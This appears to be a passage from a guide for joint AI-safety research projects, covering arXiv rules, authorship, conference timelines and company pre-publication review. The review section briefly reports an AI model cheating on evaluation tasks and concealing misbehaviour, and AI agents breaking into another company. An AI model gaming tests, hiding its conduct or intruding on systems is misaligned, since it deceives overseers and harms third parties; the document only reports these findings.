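A first-time arXiv submitter now needs an endorser who has enough papers in the same subject area, submitted between three months and five years earlier. Endorsers should either know the author or look at the paper, but they don't have to check whether it is correct. arXiv also tells them to endorse only people who are submitting their own work.

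Two fellows without a university would have to find an endorser, and arXiv advises against emailing dozens of strangers. Joint projects rarely have this problem, because only the submitter needs an endorsement. A supervisor or student who has already posted in the computer science section can upload the paper, and the other authors can then link it to their accounts. In 2022, some commenters wanted to pay one person to convert and upload posts for everyone. The limit of two papers a month and the rule about endorsing only authors now make that impractical, though a freelancer could still convert the posts.

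arXiv has a stricter rule for conceptual essays. Since October 2025, its computer science section has accepted review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference has peer-reviewed and accepted them, according to *Attention Authors* (2025). The Decoder reports that authors have to provide proof of acceptance, and that arXiv introduced the requirement after receiving many such articles, a lot of them written with AI. arXiv says it never officially accepted these types of article and that moderators had let them through. Ordinary research papers are exempt, including those about the social effects of technology.

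Suppose the nonprofit researcher writes an essay arguing that companies shouldn't rely on deception probes. This is probably a position paper, so he can't put it on arXiv until a journal or conference accepts it, and acceptance at a workshop is unlikely to be enough. Hendrycks had recommended arXiv's Computers and Society category for conceptual work, but that category is in the computer science section, so the same rule applies. If the essay instead derived new results about which kinds of deception a probe can detect, moderators might consider it a research article. Renaming it wouldn't help if it was still an opinion piece or a proposal for future research, which *Policies for specific content types* lists among the things arXiv typically turns down.

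He could submit the essay to the NeurIPS position paper track, but he might wait a long time for a decision. NeurIPS (2025) apologized for missing its timetable in the track's first year. More reviewers than expected did not finish their reviews, and the organizers needed emergency reviewers to get three reviews for every paper.

A university partner's repository may be a quicker option. Stanford authors can deposit the reviews and position papers that arXiv now refuses in the Stanford Digital Repository, which immediately gives them a DOI, a permanent identifier that others can cite. An author without a university could use a public repository, as Byrnes did, or leave the essay on the forum.

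### Whether a forum post establishes priority

Priority is credit for reaching a result first. A dated public post is good evidence of who had an idea when, but conferences don't necessarily treat it like a paper. The LessWrong post about arXiv tentatively raised the worry that someone might build slightly on a forum post and claim the whole result, because posts don't seem to count.

The 2026 NeurIPS rule on contemporaneous work covers papers that appeared online after 1 March and treats arXiv papers and published papers the same. It doesn't mention forum posts, and the area chair decides harder questions, including how to date a publication.

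Suppose the nonprofit had posted its probe result on LessWrong on 10 February 2026, and another group had submitted the same finding to NeurIPS in May. If the area chair treated the post as a paper, it would count as prior work, and the other group would have to show what it had added. Otherwise, the post might not affect the decision. A post could reasonably be treated as a paper if it gave a full account with methods and results, but not if it only suggested in a few paragraphs that somebody try a probe.

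If the nonprofit had posted in April instead, even a complete paper on arXiv wouldn't have stopped the other group from publishing. The rule protects people who arrive at a result slightly later, as long as they discuss the earlier work. Any paper that influenced a submission counts as prior work whatever its date, but the first group may struggle to prove the influence.

Moderation can delay a preprint. *Availability of submissions* explains that arXiv assigns a paper's identifier when it announces the paper, and can't backdate it. A paper uploaded on 27 February but announced on 3 March would have a March identifier, and the area chair would have to decide which date mattered. Such delays may become more common, since Boboris reports that September's submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets. A forum post appears at once, but its authors can edit it later, so they should save a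 dated copy if priority matters.

Early posting can also cause confusion during review. A reviewer who finds the team's signed post may think that another group published the result first. The authors can't reply that the post is theirs, because their responses must be anonymous. They would probably have to ask the programme chairs to compare the names on the post and the submission.

### ICLR's blog post track

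Since 2022, ICLR has run a track for peer-reviewed blog posts, a format between a forum post and a paper. Accepted posts can be presented as posters at the main conference. The 2026 *Call For Blogposts* invited posts that review earlier work, offer a new interpretation of a known idea, or discuss issues such as reproducibility and the effects of AI on society. It also welcomed "cool research ideas that you tried but did not work out."

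The failed probe fits that last description well. The team would have to explain clearly what it tried, but the organizers, unlike NeurIPS, didn't ask for negative results to overturn a common belief. They said they wanted ideas and clear writing more than elaborate graphics.

Preparing the post takes some technical work. Authors write it in ICLR's template with a short abstract, a table of contents and a bibliography, remove their names, and submit it as a proposed change to a shared code repository. The system automatically rejects submissions that edit any files in the repository other than the post's own. ICLR builds a public web page from the post's files, and the authors enter its address on OpenReview. The account they submit from may reveal who they are, so ICLR asks reviewers not to look at the repository's history and suggests that authors who want full anonymity create a new account.

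The track is a poor place for a second version of a paper because authors may not use it to advertise their own or their lab's past publications. If they write about other people's papers, they must declare any conflict of interest, such as a collaboration in the past three years, and reviewers then judge whether the post is critical enough. A fellow reviewing the literature on probes would have to declare any papers by a mentor.

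Review is also slow. Posts for the 2026 edition were due on 7 December 2025, and decisions came 76 days later, on 21 February. If the 2027 edition has a similar deadline, the June team would have about 15 weeks after its programme ends to write up the failed probe. The student would get a peer-reviewed publication, but she should ask whether her department counts a blog post.

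## Authorship and credit between universities and safety organizations

For both the forum post and the paper, the June team has to decide who is an author, what order the names come in, which organizations appear beside them, whom to thank, and who will answer for mistakes. The partners may care about different decisions. For example, the nonprofit may want readers to see its name, while the PhD student mainly wants hers to come first.

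### Written standards and an unwritten custom

The best-known definition of an author comes from medicine. ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, by the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, gives four criteria, and an author should meet all of them:

- making a substantial contribution to the idea or design of the work, or to acquiring, analysing or interpreting its data
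- drafting the paper, or reviewing it critically for its intellectual content
- approving the final version
- accepting accountability for the whole work, which means making sure that someone investigates and resolves any question about its accuracy

People who only raised money, supervised a research group in a general way or corrected the language belong in the acknowledgements. The committee also warns against using the criteria to exclude people, since a senior author could keep a junior one off the paper by never showing her the draft. Anyone who made a substantial contribution should therefore have the chance to review and approve it. The Publication Plan's *ICMJE Recommendations 2026 update* (2026) reports that the latest edition has a new section on AI use and revised guidance on listing funding sources and affiliations.

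Medical editors' authorship criteria don't bind machine learning teams, but they are a useful test when partners disagree. The Contributor Role Taxonomy (CRediT) instead describes what each person did. *CRediT role descriptors*, from the American standards body NISO, defines 14 roles, including conceptualization (the research idea), software, investigation (running the experiments), project administration, funding acquisition and two kinds of writing. The supervision role covers mentorship from outside the core team. CRediT doesn't determine who is an author, so someone can have a role and be named only in the acknowledgments.

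Computer scientists usually list the person who did most of the work first and the senior supervisor last. Pei, Yang and Wu (2025), in *Hidden Division of Labor in Scientific Teams*, looked for this custom in the source files of arXiv papers. Many authors define macros, which are shortcuts for typing symbols or phrases, and reuse them for years. If only one author of a new paper has used one of its macros before, that author probably wrote some of the paper. In 76,749 computer science papers, first authors contributed the most by this measure, and contributions declined down the list. Across all fields, last authors devoted more of their writing to introductions and discussions, while first authors devoted more of theirs to methods and results.

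The method measures writing and can't detect who ran experiments. It also undercounts first-time authors, including many fellows, because they have no earlier macros to trace. Still, the results fit the custom well enough to explain why a hiring committee would care about author order.

The custom for ordering authors suits a student and an adviser better than a joint project. On the June team, the student and both fellows each have a claim to be first author, and the mentor, the nonprofit researcher and the student's supervisor might each expect to be last.

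### Contribution notes in recent papers

Some teams explain their author lists in a short note. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025), produced as part of MATS, studies which steps in a language model's written reasoning matter most. Its two first authors both contributed to the research, engineering and writing. Neel Nanda was the main supervisor. Arthur Conmy proposed one of the methods, which measures each sentence's importance, and gave guidance throughout.

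The acknowledgements also thank Stefan Heimersheim for suggestions, including ideas for experiments. Both he and Conmy supplied ideas, but only Conmy is an author. Conmy's idea became a named method, and he stayed involved until the end. Either could justify the difference, but the note doesn't give the reason.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of the technical and safety features of AI agents, had a larger team, with nine people listed by their initials in its contribution statement. L.S. led the project, developed the method and co-wrote the paper. Six others annotated agents and prepared data, with Y.D. leading the work on Chinese agents. S.C. and N.K. supervised, helped with the ideas and methods, and co-wrote the paper. MATS paid stipends to L.S. and one of the annotators. The authors thank MATS and their research manager, Keivan Navaie, for organizational help and research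 support.

The annotators would probably meet ICMJE's authorship criteria, since they acquired data and every author reviewed the final paper. But the statement doesn't mention accountability, so a reader who finds a mistake in an agent's entry can tell which annotator to ask only if the agent is Chinese.

*MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) uses a more formal layout, a grid that shows nine authors' roles under CRediT. Four of the nine are joint first authors with equal contributions, and Glenn Matlin is senior and corresponding author.

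Shared first authorship would suit a programme team of three or four people who did similar work, but one name still comes first, and citations to papers with long author lists usually give only that name. AISTATS requires accepted papers to cite by author and year, so its readers would see only one of the joint first authors' names. A student should check whether her department treats shared first authorship as equivalent to sole first authorship.

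A contribution note also shows who can answer questions. ICMJE says each author should know which co-authors are responsible for which parts. NeurIPS holds authors responsible for everything in the paper, including AI-generated text and references. If someone finds a bug in the June team's evaluation a year later, the note's software entry would show whom to ask.

One weakness of these notes, as Pei and colleagues point out, is that authors report their own contributions and the corresponding or senior author often decides what goes in them. A fellow who thinks the mentor's draft understates her work should raise it before she leaves, while the others still remember who did what.

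### Programmes as affiliations

Programmes differ on whether they want to be listed as an affiliation, which shows where someone did the work, or in the acknowledgements, which show who helped. The *Authorship Contribution Guidelines* of Apart Research, a safety organization, ask everyone in its lab programme to list Apart as at least a secondary affiliation on papers that come directly from its projects. The *Publication and Presentation Policy* (2026) of Neuromatch, an education nonprofit whose programmes include one on AI sentience, encourages participants to list Neuromatch as an affiliation and allows those without a university post to use it as their only one.

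*Thought Anchors* and the Agent Index both credit MATS in their acknowledgements. This makes its role clearer than an affiliation would, because readers learn that it paid stipends or hosted the project. But a funder who counts papers by affiliation would miss any that credit the programme only in the acknowledgements.

MIT advises authors to list the institution where they were working or studying when they did the research, even if they have since moved, and lets them give a current address separately. Under this advice, a fellow who joins an AI company in October would still list the programme on the June team's paper. If she listed only the company, readers might think the company had run the study. If the PhD student did the work while visiting the nonprofit, she could list both it and her university.

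Conference profiles need more detail about affiliations than the paper does. NeurIPS asks for every affiliation from the past three years, including part-time consulting, so that it can avoid assigning submissions to reviewers at the same organizations. An incomplete profile can lead to desk rejection, so a fellow should probably add the programme to her profile even if the paper mentions it only in the acknowledgements.

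### Five people who may or may not be authors

| Person | Likely CRediT roles | Author under ICMJE? |
|---|---|---|
| Mentor who gave the idea and an hour a week | Conceptualization, supervision | Yes, if she also reviews and approves the paper |
| PhD supervisor who took no part | None, or funding acquisition | No |
| Research manager | Project administration | Usually not |
| Fellow who left before the rebuttal | Investigation, software, writing | Yes, if she approves the final version |
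| Nonprofit engineer who built the evaluation but needs no papers | Software, methodology | Yes, unless he declines |

Over a 12-week programme, the mentor works 12 hours and the fellows work 960 in total. Her commitment is light even for a part-time scheme. *Mentor*, a recruitment listing for the remote programme SPAR, gives the expected commitment as two to ten hours a week. But ICMJE sets no minimum number of hours, and choosing the question can matter more than any later decision. The mentor is an author if she reads the draft critically, but she belongs in the acknowledgements if she never opens it, even though the idea was hers. It is less clear whether she should be the last author. The nonprofit researcher has a better claim to that position if he met the fellows every day and redesigned the experiments with them.

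A supervisor who didn't contribute to a paper shouldn't be listed as an author, but it is hard for his student to leave him off. He pays for her desk and will write her references, and he may assume that his name goes on everything she publishes. ICLR acknowledges that junior researchers in large groups don't always control which papers their group's leader expects to co-author. The student could offer him real work in June, such as choosing the baselines and checking the statistics. If he declines, she can thank him in the acknowledgments, and her affiliation will still credit the university.

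MATS describes one of its research managers as giving fellows technical guidance and coaching. Thanking the manager by name, as the Agent Index does, seems right for someone who kept the project on schedule. But if the manager noticed that the probe was detecting an evasive tone and designed the test that proved it, they contributed to the science, whatever their job title, and the team should invite them to review the draft.

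A fellow who ran the main experiments and left in August has clearly earned a place on the author list. Neuromatch's policy is to thank participants who contributed in the early stages but didn't complete the project, which much better describes someone who dropped out in week three. It is less clear whether the fellow should keep her position on the list if the student does all the remaining work. In *nnActive*, a medical imaging paper, Lüth, Traub and colleagues (2025) explain that Paul Jaeger left their three-year project half a year before the end, missed the writing phase and offered to give up the last-author position. Their note still lists him among those who reviewed the text. Traub had joined only in the final year, at first as support, and became one of two core contributors. Describing these changes openly seems fairer to both men than leaving the author list unexplained.

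The departed fellow also has to approve changes made without her. The Doss-Gollin Lab, a university research group, expects the corresponding author to keep all co-authors informed as a manuscript changes during peer review. For the June team, that means sending the fellow the revised paper in November and the final version in the spring.

The engineer may say that he doesn't care about papers and that someone else can have his place. But he can't transfer authorship, and ICMJE wants everyone who meets its criteria to be listed as an author. He can decline by refusing to approve the paper or answer for it, in which case the team should acknowledge him instead. The student would then be responsible for an evaluation whose builder hasn't committed to helping if someone questions it, so it would be better to persuade the engineer to be a middle author. Apart Research expects contribution sections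 partly because a middle author may have built all of a project's infrastructure and otherwise have no way to show it on a CV. Such a section also protects the engineer if he later decides he needs papers.

### Author lists close before the work ends

Conferences force teams to make some of these decisions early. The table shows when names and order become final at three of them.

| Conference | Names final | Order final |
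|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2026 | 4 May 2026 | With the camera-ready version |
| ICLR 2027 | Abstract deadline in September 2026 | Paper deadline in September 2026, or possibly the end of the rebuttal |
| AISTATS 2027 | 29 September 2026 | Some time after acceptance |

ICLR's author guidelines are inconsistent about when author order can change. In one answer, ICLR allows changes only until the paper deadline, but in another it allows them during the rebuttal. The June team should assume that the earlier date applies.

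The rules stop authors from leaving as well as joining. Suppose the nonprofit researcher decides in October that the probe's results are wrong, but the student disagrees. The student can't remove his name, so unless they agree, the team has to withdraw the paper or keep him as an author of results he no longer believes. ICLR would keep a withdrawn paper online with his name on it. ICMJE is more flexible and advises journal editors to ask for an explanation of the change and a statement signed by every listed author, including the person joining or leaving.

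Because the author list is fixed, it is also risky to add people for work they have only promised. If the team adds the engineer in September because he has promised to run experiments for reviewers, he remains an author even if he never runs them. The sounder rule is to judge people by what they have done by the abstract deadline, though this will occasionally be unfair to someone who helps later.

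### Disclosing money

Accepted NeurIPS papers must include a statement of funding and competing interests. Authors have to list third-party support for the work over the 36 months before submission, including stipends, computing and help with data or programming. A paper by the June team would need to list the fellows' stipends and computing allowance, the student's scholarship, and probably any grant that paid for the nonprofit researcher's time. NeurIPS doesn't explain whether authors should name a programme's donors as well as the programme. Neuromatch's standard acknowledgement for its AI sentience programme names both the programme and its funder, Longview Philanthropy.

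Competing interests are financial relationships outside the project that could seem to influence what the authors wrote, whatever the amount. NeurIPS's examples include part-time jobs, lecture fees, travel support and donated hardware. Authors don't need to list their primary affiliation again. They must list money "promised to be paid", so a fellow who had already accepted a job at the company whose model she was testing should probably disclose the job.

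The statement of funders and outside income goes into the camera-ready version, because an anonymous submission can't include acknowledgements. By then, the fellows may have been gone for months. It is much easier to ask each of them for this information during the last week of the programme.

### Gift authorship

*Shifting norms in scholarly publications* (2025) describes gift authorship as listing a senior colleague as an author when they did too little to deserve it, or as junior researchers sharing authorship without justification to help each other's careers. A 1998 study had already found the practice to be common in medical publications.

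ICLR acknowledges that its 2027 limits could lead qualified people to "peddle" gift authorships on work they didn't do. It monitors submissions for such arrangements, asks anyone who learns of one to email the programme chairs, and trusts senior researchers to refuse them.

Xing and Brian (2026), in *Governance Outruns Analysis*, modelled the incentive. Suppose an unpublished lead author gets credit *c*₁ for a paper written alone and *c*₂ for one with a second author. Alone, she can submit one paper. With a qualified co-author on everything, she can submit *M* papers, up to ICLR's limit of 20, so adding the co-author pays if

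*M* × *c*₂ > *c*₁.

For someone with 20 papers, adding a second author increases her total credit unless that author takes at least 95% of her credit. Few fellows have 20 papers, but with two, she still benefits if she keeps more than half the credit. The real incentive is stronger than in the model because her first paper doesn't need a qualified author. She can add the name only to the second paper and receive *c*₁ + *c*₂, which is always more than *c*₁.

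The incentive to add a gift author doesn't show that teams will do so. Xing and Brian applied the new rules to the previous cycle's 19,814 submissions, including withdrawn and desk-rejected ones, and found that only about 9% had no qualified author, so most teams wouldn't need to add one. Nobody was the only qualified author on more than six submissions, so someone who lends their name to fifteen unrelated teams in 2027 should be easy to notice. But a mentor who lends their name to one pair of fellows would look like any other mentor, and ICLR would probably find out only if somebody reported it.

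A team that borrows a mentor's name also takes a risk, since ICLR may reject the papers of a frequent author who neglects her reviews. If a mentor on five papers has a 10% chance of not finishing her reviews, all five have a 10% chance of facing rejection together. The expected loss is half a paper, the same as if each paper faced a separate 10% risk, but a team with one paper can't spread its risk. In the previous cycle, 899 submissions had a single qualified author who was on at least three papers. A team can't see whether its mentor is doing her reviews, and it can't replace her after the abstract deadline.

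Xing and Brian would let any team submit up to 20 papers, and adding a qualified co-author would increase the team's reviewing duties rather than the number of papers it could submit. That would remove the incentive for gift authorship, but it would also remove the limit ICLR wanted on bulk submissions by newcomers. It might also tempt a team to leave out a mentor who deserved authorship, to avoid the extra reviewing.

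At safety organizations, fellows often lack a publication record and mentors often have one, so it can be hard to tell gift authorship from fair credit. A published researcher who helps design the experiments is an ordinary collaborator, but adding her name to a finished paper the day before the abstract deadline is gift authorship, even if she makes a few comments on the draft.

### An agreement for the first week

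ICMJE advises researchers to decide who will be an author while planning the work and to revise the decision as the work changes. The Doss-Gollin Lab writes "paper contracts" early in a project that cover research questions, hypotheses, authorship, and contributions. A joint project could use a shorter document. The answers below are one possibility for the June team.

| Question | Possible answer |
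|---|---|
| Who is an author? | The student, both fellows, the nonprofit researcher and the engineer, plus the mentor if she reviews the draft |
| Who is first? | The student and the fellow who runs most of the experiments share first place, with the student's name first if she writes the paper and handles the rebuttal |
| Who is last? | Whoever has supervised most closely by the end of the programme |
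| What if someone leaves? | They stay on the list if they did substantial work, and have a week to approve each new version |
| Who answers for errors? | The engineer for the evaluation, the fellows for the experiments, the student for the text |
| Which organizations appear? | The university, nonprofit and programme as affiliations, with funders in the acknowledgements |
| When do the answers become final? | Names three days before ICLR's abstract deadline, order three days before its paper deadline |

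The same agreement should cover the forum post. If the nonprofit researcher publishes it under his name alone in August, readers will associate the result with him before the paper appears. Listing the same authors on both avoids this, although a coauthor who objects to the post's claims should be free to leave her name off it.

The team also needs a way to settle authorship disputes. ICMJE refers these to the institution where the work took place rather than to journal editors. A joint project has at least two such institutions, and they may not have equivalent procedures. The University of Rochester, for example, has guidance on resolving disputes, but a small nonprofit may have none. The partners could agree in advance on one person to settle disputes, whom they all trust and who doesn't supervise or employ anyone on the team.

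Finally, everyone should give a personal email address before the programme ends. Otherwise, a request for approval may go to an account that a fellow can no longer use. The team shouldn't treat her silence as approval.

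## Company review before publication

The June team can decide its author list by itself. But if an author works for an AI company, or if the experiments use a model that outsiders can't normally access, the company involved may require a review before publication, which can delay the paper or block it.

### Four powers over a manuscript

A company may have the right to see a draft, remove confidential information from it, delay its publication or forbid publication entirely. Authors can easily agree to a "review" without finding out which of these rights it includes.

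Letting a company see a draft poses little risk to the authors. The company can point out errors or prepare a response, and the authors can ignore its comments. How much the company can remove as confidential depends on the contract's definition. If the definition covers only customer data and training details, the authors may lose a few sentences, but if it covers everything they learned through access the company provided, they could lose all their results. A delay is tolerable if it has a limit, but a company that can delay a paper indefinitely can effectively block it.

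The table shows a typical position for each kind of author. Individual contracts vary, so it is a guide to what to ask.

| Author | See the draft | Remove confidential information | Delay | Forbid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company employee | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Academic with company funding | Usually | The company's own information only | For a fixed period | Usually not |
| Fellow who uses only public models | Only if the programme's terms say so | As for seeing the draft | As for seeing the draft | Unlikely |
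| Outside tester with private access | Usually | Yes | Yes, if publication needs approval | Sometimes, for findings that rest on non-public information |

In practice, a joint paper has to satisfy the strictest agreement that any of its authors has signed. Suppose a fellow used only public models and signed no agreement, but her mentor works for a company. The company probably can't stop the fellow from publishing her own experiments, but it can refuse to let the mentor be named as an author. She then has to wait or publish without listing him, even though he earned authorship.

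Some companies run their own mentorship programmes, such as the Anthropic Fellows Program. Fellows should ask for the publication terms before accepting a place. A company that pays a fellow's stipend may or may not review her papers as it would an employee's, and this determines which row of the table applies to her.

### How a review proceeds

Companies differ in whom they involve. A former OpenAI employee who spoke anonymously to Transformer mentioned policy, communications and legal staff. The example below is a composite that adds a research lead and a security team, since a company would plausibly want both. Suppose an engineer at the company that built the tested model co-authored the probe paper.

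The engineer's research lead reads the paper first and checks whether the work is sound and whether it reveals a method the company uses. Lawyers then look for trade secrets, personal data and anything the company has promised a third party it would keep private. They may also want time to file a patent application, because in many countries a company can lose the right to patent an invention by describing it publicly.

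A security team would ask whether the paper helps an attacker. A precise account of which internal signals the probe reads might help someone write a prompt that doesn't trigger it. Policy staff consider how a regulator might use the findings. Communications staff consider what headlines the paper could produce, and they might object to a sentence such as "the model lies to users in 6% of conversations" even if every earlier reviewer had approved it.

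Several reviewers can hold up a paper even if each is fairly lenient. If five reviewers each objected to 10% of manuscripts, independently of one another, only about 59% would get through without an objection (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59).

Companies are open about some of these reasons. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because malicious actors could use some of it and some, such as information about computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Reputation isn't among the reasons given, though former employees emphasize it.

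### What insiders have described

The former employee told Transformer that OpenAI's reviewers searched papers and blog posts for potentially unflattering implications, in what he called an "enormous apparatus". Most of the feedback from outside the research team concerned how the work would look. He said the review also affected which projects people took on, since nobody wants to spend months on something they expect they won't be able to publish. Transformer also quotes a former OpenAI researcher, possibly the same person, who said the bar was much lower for claims about how good AI will be than for claims about its downsides.

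This testimony is anonymous, and a researcher whose paper ran into trouble may judge the process too harshly. The account of project choice is still plausible, because it only requires people to anticipate a refusal.

In spring 2025, the Financial Times cited seven current and former Google DeepMind scientists who described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) lists a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI among the changes. Two people said researchers often had to convince several staff members that a paper was worth publishing. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that the company blocked some papers entirely.

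Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that the company held back work showing weaker performance by Google's own models and work exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's. Publishing the second kind could have made Google look better, so withholding both suggests the company wanted to avoid trouble in general, which is little better for a co-author who needs the paper.

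These sources are also unnamed, and they don't say how many papers the company stopped or whether safety research counted as "strategic". If it did, a six-month embargo would hold a joint paper ready for ICLR on 25 September 2026 until 25 March 2027. That is two months after the ICML deadline, so the paper would have to wait for NeurIPS in May.

Employees may also be unsure what they can tell outside collaborators during a project. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it dismissed three people for "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak to third parties. Before a joint project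 starts, the company's engineer should get written permission for what he may share, and the other authors shouldn't press him for more.

### What METR discloses about OpenAI's approval

Outside testers have left a better public record of company review than employees have, and METR has been the most explicit. METR's (2026) report on GPT-5.6 Sol opens with a note that OpenAI's communications and legal team "required review and approval of this post", citing the sensitive information METR had received. METR put the same note on its November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

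According to a footnote, METR and OpenAI had an informal understanding that the reviewers would check for confidential information and intellectual property but would not approve conclusions about risk. METR did not change its conclusions, takeaways or tone because of the review. It was free to publish anything that depended only on public information, but OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

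METR's estimates of how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete ranged from about 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR counted the model's attempts to cheat, and METR considered none of them robust. It relied partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared to judge that the model was not far beyond others. If those scores had been confidential, OpenAI could have stopped METR from publishing that judgement.

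OpenAI still approved the publication of a report in which METR wrote that it had detected more cheating by the model than by any public model it had tested on the same software, and that the model had concealed misbehaviour. This counts against the idea that OpenAI's reviewers remove everything embarrassing, but we can't tell from it how they treat papers by employees, who have less freedom to object.

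Readers sometimes have to trust reasoning that relies on confidential information. In the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report, METR forecast an upper limit on what OpenAI's models might do within six months. A table lists the assurances that OpenAI gave in support of METR's assumptions. The entry for the forecast records only that OpenAI shared confidential information, which METR found reassuring but readers cannot check.

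A tester can limit the harm from redactions by describing what was removed. Lucas Sato of METR did this on LessWrong for METR's earlier report on GPT-5. The redactions covered details of the list of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. He repeated that none of them had affected the conclusions.

OpenAI's feedback had more influence on a later report by METR and Redwood Research, which investigated after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, OpenAI redacted non-public information, and the two nonprofits edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to its comments. They stood by their findings and said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. They also admitted that a worry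 about deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents had shaped their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting.

That admission is the best evidence available on how review affects outsiders, because named organizations are describing their own behaviour. OpenAI could influence the tone without a veto because the evaluators hoped it would give them access again.

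### New terms for outside evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators working in their offices could carry secrets to rivals. One proposal was to have employees watch the evaluators work.

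Both companies gave a different account. Anthropic said the description didn't fit all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over full texts, that it normally redacts confidential information, and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions. Reuters has also seen a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

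Ten days later, Anthropic announced terms for three levels of access (Reuters, *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*).

| Level | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval, but Anthropic can redact, and the evaluator can publicly challenge redactions |
| Third | Roughly that of an employee | Similar to the second level |

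Six METR staff have third-level access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, has first-level access and is reviewing a chapter of a risk report. The people who see the most do not face the tightest publication rules, which suggests that the rules reflect trust and not only a need to protect secrets. This fits what Anthropic said about new firms. A university group with no history at the company would presumably start at the first level, where the company can block publication by withholding approval.

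Even at the third level, Anthropic keeps customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture off limits. A company doesn't need to redact material that researchers never saw. Companies can also control access informally. The Hugging Face investigation was supposed to take two days but took six, over three visits, and the investigators received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps.

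These terms apply to evaluations, and a joint academic paper may get different ones. METR's first Frontier Risk Report is another precedent. METR tested internal models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and wrote a private report for each company. The companies approved which non-public evidence could appear in the public version but had no editorial control over that version. A university and a company could similarly produce a full internal report for the company and a paper that draws on the parts the company clears.

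### Why universities refuse a veto

University contracts with companies commonly give the sponsor 30 to 90 days to read a manuscript, ask the authors to remove the sponsor's confidential information and, if necessary, file for a patent. After that, the authors can publish even if the sponsor dislikes the results.

A company veto over publication would conflict with the university's purpose. A student has to submit a thesis that examiners can read, and she can't do that if the company blocks it. An academic whose sponsor can suppress bad results will also find it hard to persuade anyone that the published results are reliable.

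In the United States, export-control rules also give universities a legal reason to refuse a sponsor's veto over publication. The rules exempt research that a university is free to publish. If the university accepts a veto, it can lose the exemption, and some foreign students may then need a licence to work on the project. A short review for the sponsor's confidential information or for patentable inventions doesn't remove the exemption.

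A safety nonprofit may have no such policy, and no contracts office to enforce one. It can sign an agreement that its university partner would refuse, perhaps months before the partner joins. The student's university can't undo that agreement. Before the student starts work, she should ask to see every agreement that covers the model or the data, and check that her thesis has the same protection as the paper.

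### A 60-day review before a conference deadline

If the June team gets access to a company's unreleased model and the company has 60 days to review any manuscript, the team cannot meet ICLR's 25 September deadline. It would have to send the company a finished paper by 27 July, only eight weeks into the project. To allow a month for writing, it would have to begin the draft in its fourth week.

The 60-day review also delays the forum post. If the team finishes the post on 24 August, the review ends on 23 October, and the developer may have replaced the tested model by then.

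ICML is feasible if the fellows have an extension. The table works back from its deadline in January.

| Date | Day of review | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 7 September 2026 | – | Extension begins |
| 23 October 2026 | – | Results final, writing begins |
| 23 November 2026 | 0 | Company receives the complete manuscript |
| 14 January 2027 | 52 | Abstract due |
| 22 January 2027 | 60 | Review ends, paper due |

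The extension therefore gives the team less than seven weeks for extra experiments, although the deadline is four and a half months away. The company must also clear the abstract eight days before its review period ends, because the team has to enter the abstract in the conference system by then.

This plan has no room for changes. Suppose the company replies on Monday 18 January, with four days left.

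| Request | Work needed | Ready by 22 January? |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the name of an internal tool | Minutes | Yes |
| Give computing costs as ranges | Hours, including new figures | Yes |
| Remove extracts from the model's reasoning | Find similar extracts from an open model and rewrite a section | Only if the team has some already |
| Remove every result from the unreleased model | Repeat the main experiments elsewhere | No |

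If the team misses the deadline, the next one is probably for NeurIPS in early May, about 15 weeks later. To leave two weeks for changes, the team would have to deliver the manuscript on 9 November and start writing on 9 October, which cuts the time for extra experiments to under five weeks.

It would be safer to build the paper's main claim on models with public weights and treat the company's model as an additional test. The student could then drop the section on the company's model in January and still submit. The published paper would omit the result the nonprofit researcher cares about most, but the company already has that result.

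If a 60-day review clause also applies to each new result after submission, the authors can't report new experiments on the company's model during ICLR's two-week rebuttal. The agreement should give the company a few working days to review revisions and replies to reviewers. The company also has to finish its main review before submission rather than before acceptance, because ICLR makes every submission public.

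A company can review a report in much less than sixty days. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for review on 14 November 2025 and published its report that month, so the review took at most 16 days. OpenAI had a reason to hurry because the report concerned one of its new models, but a company reviewing a student's paper may have no such reason.

### Safe disclosure and selective publication

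The strongest reason to accept review is that researchers may have nothing to publish without it. The probe needs access to a model's internal activity, and the developer of a closed model has no obligation to share that. METR considers it valuable for companies to be able to share technical details in confidence, and reasonable for them to check reports for accidental leaks.

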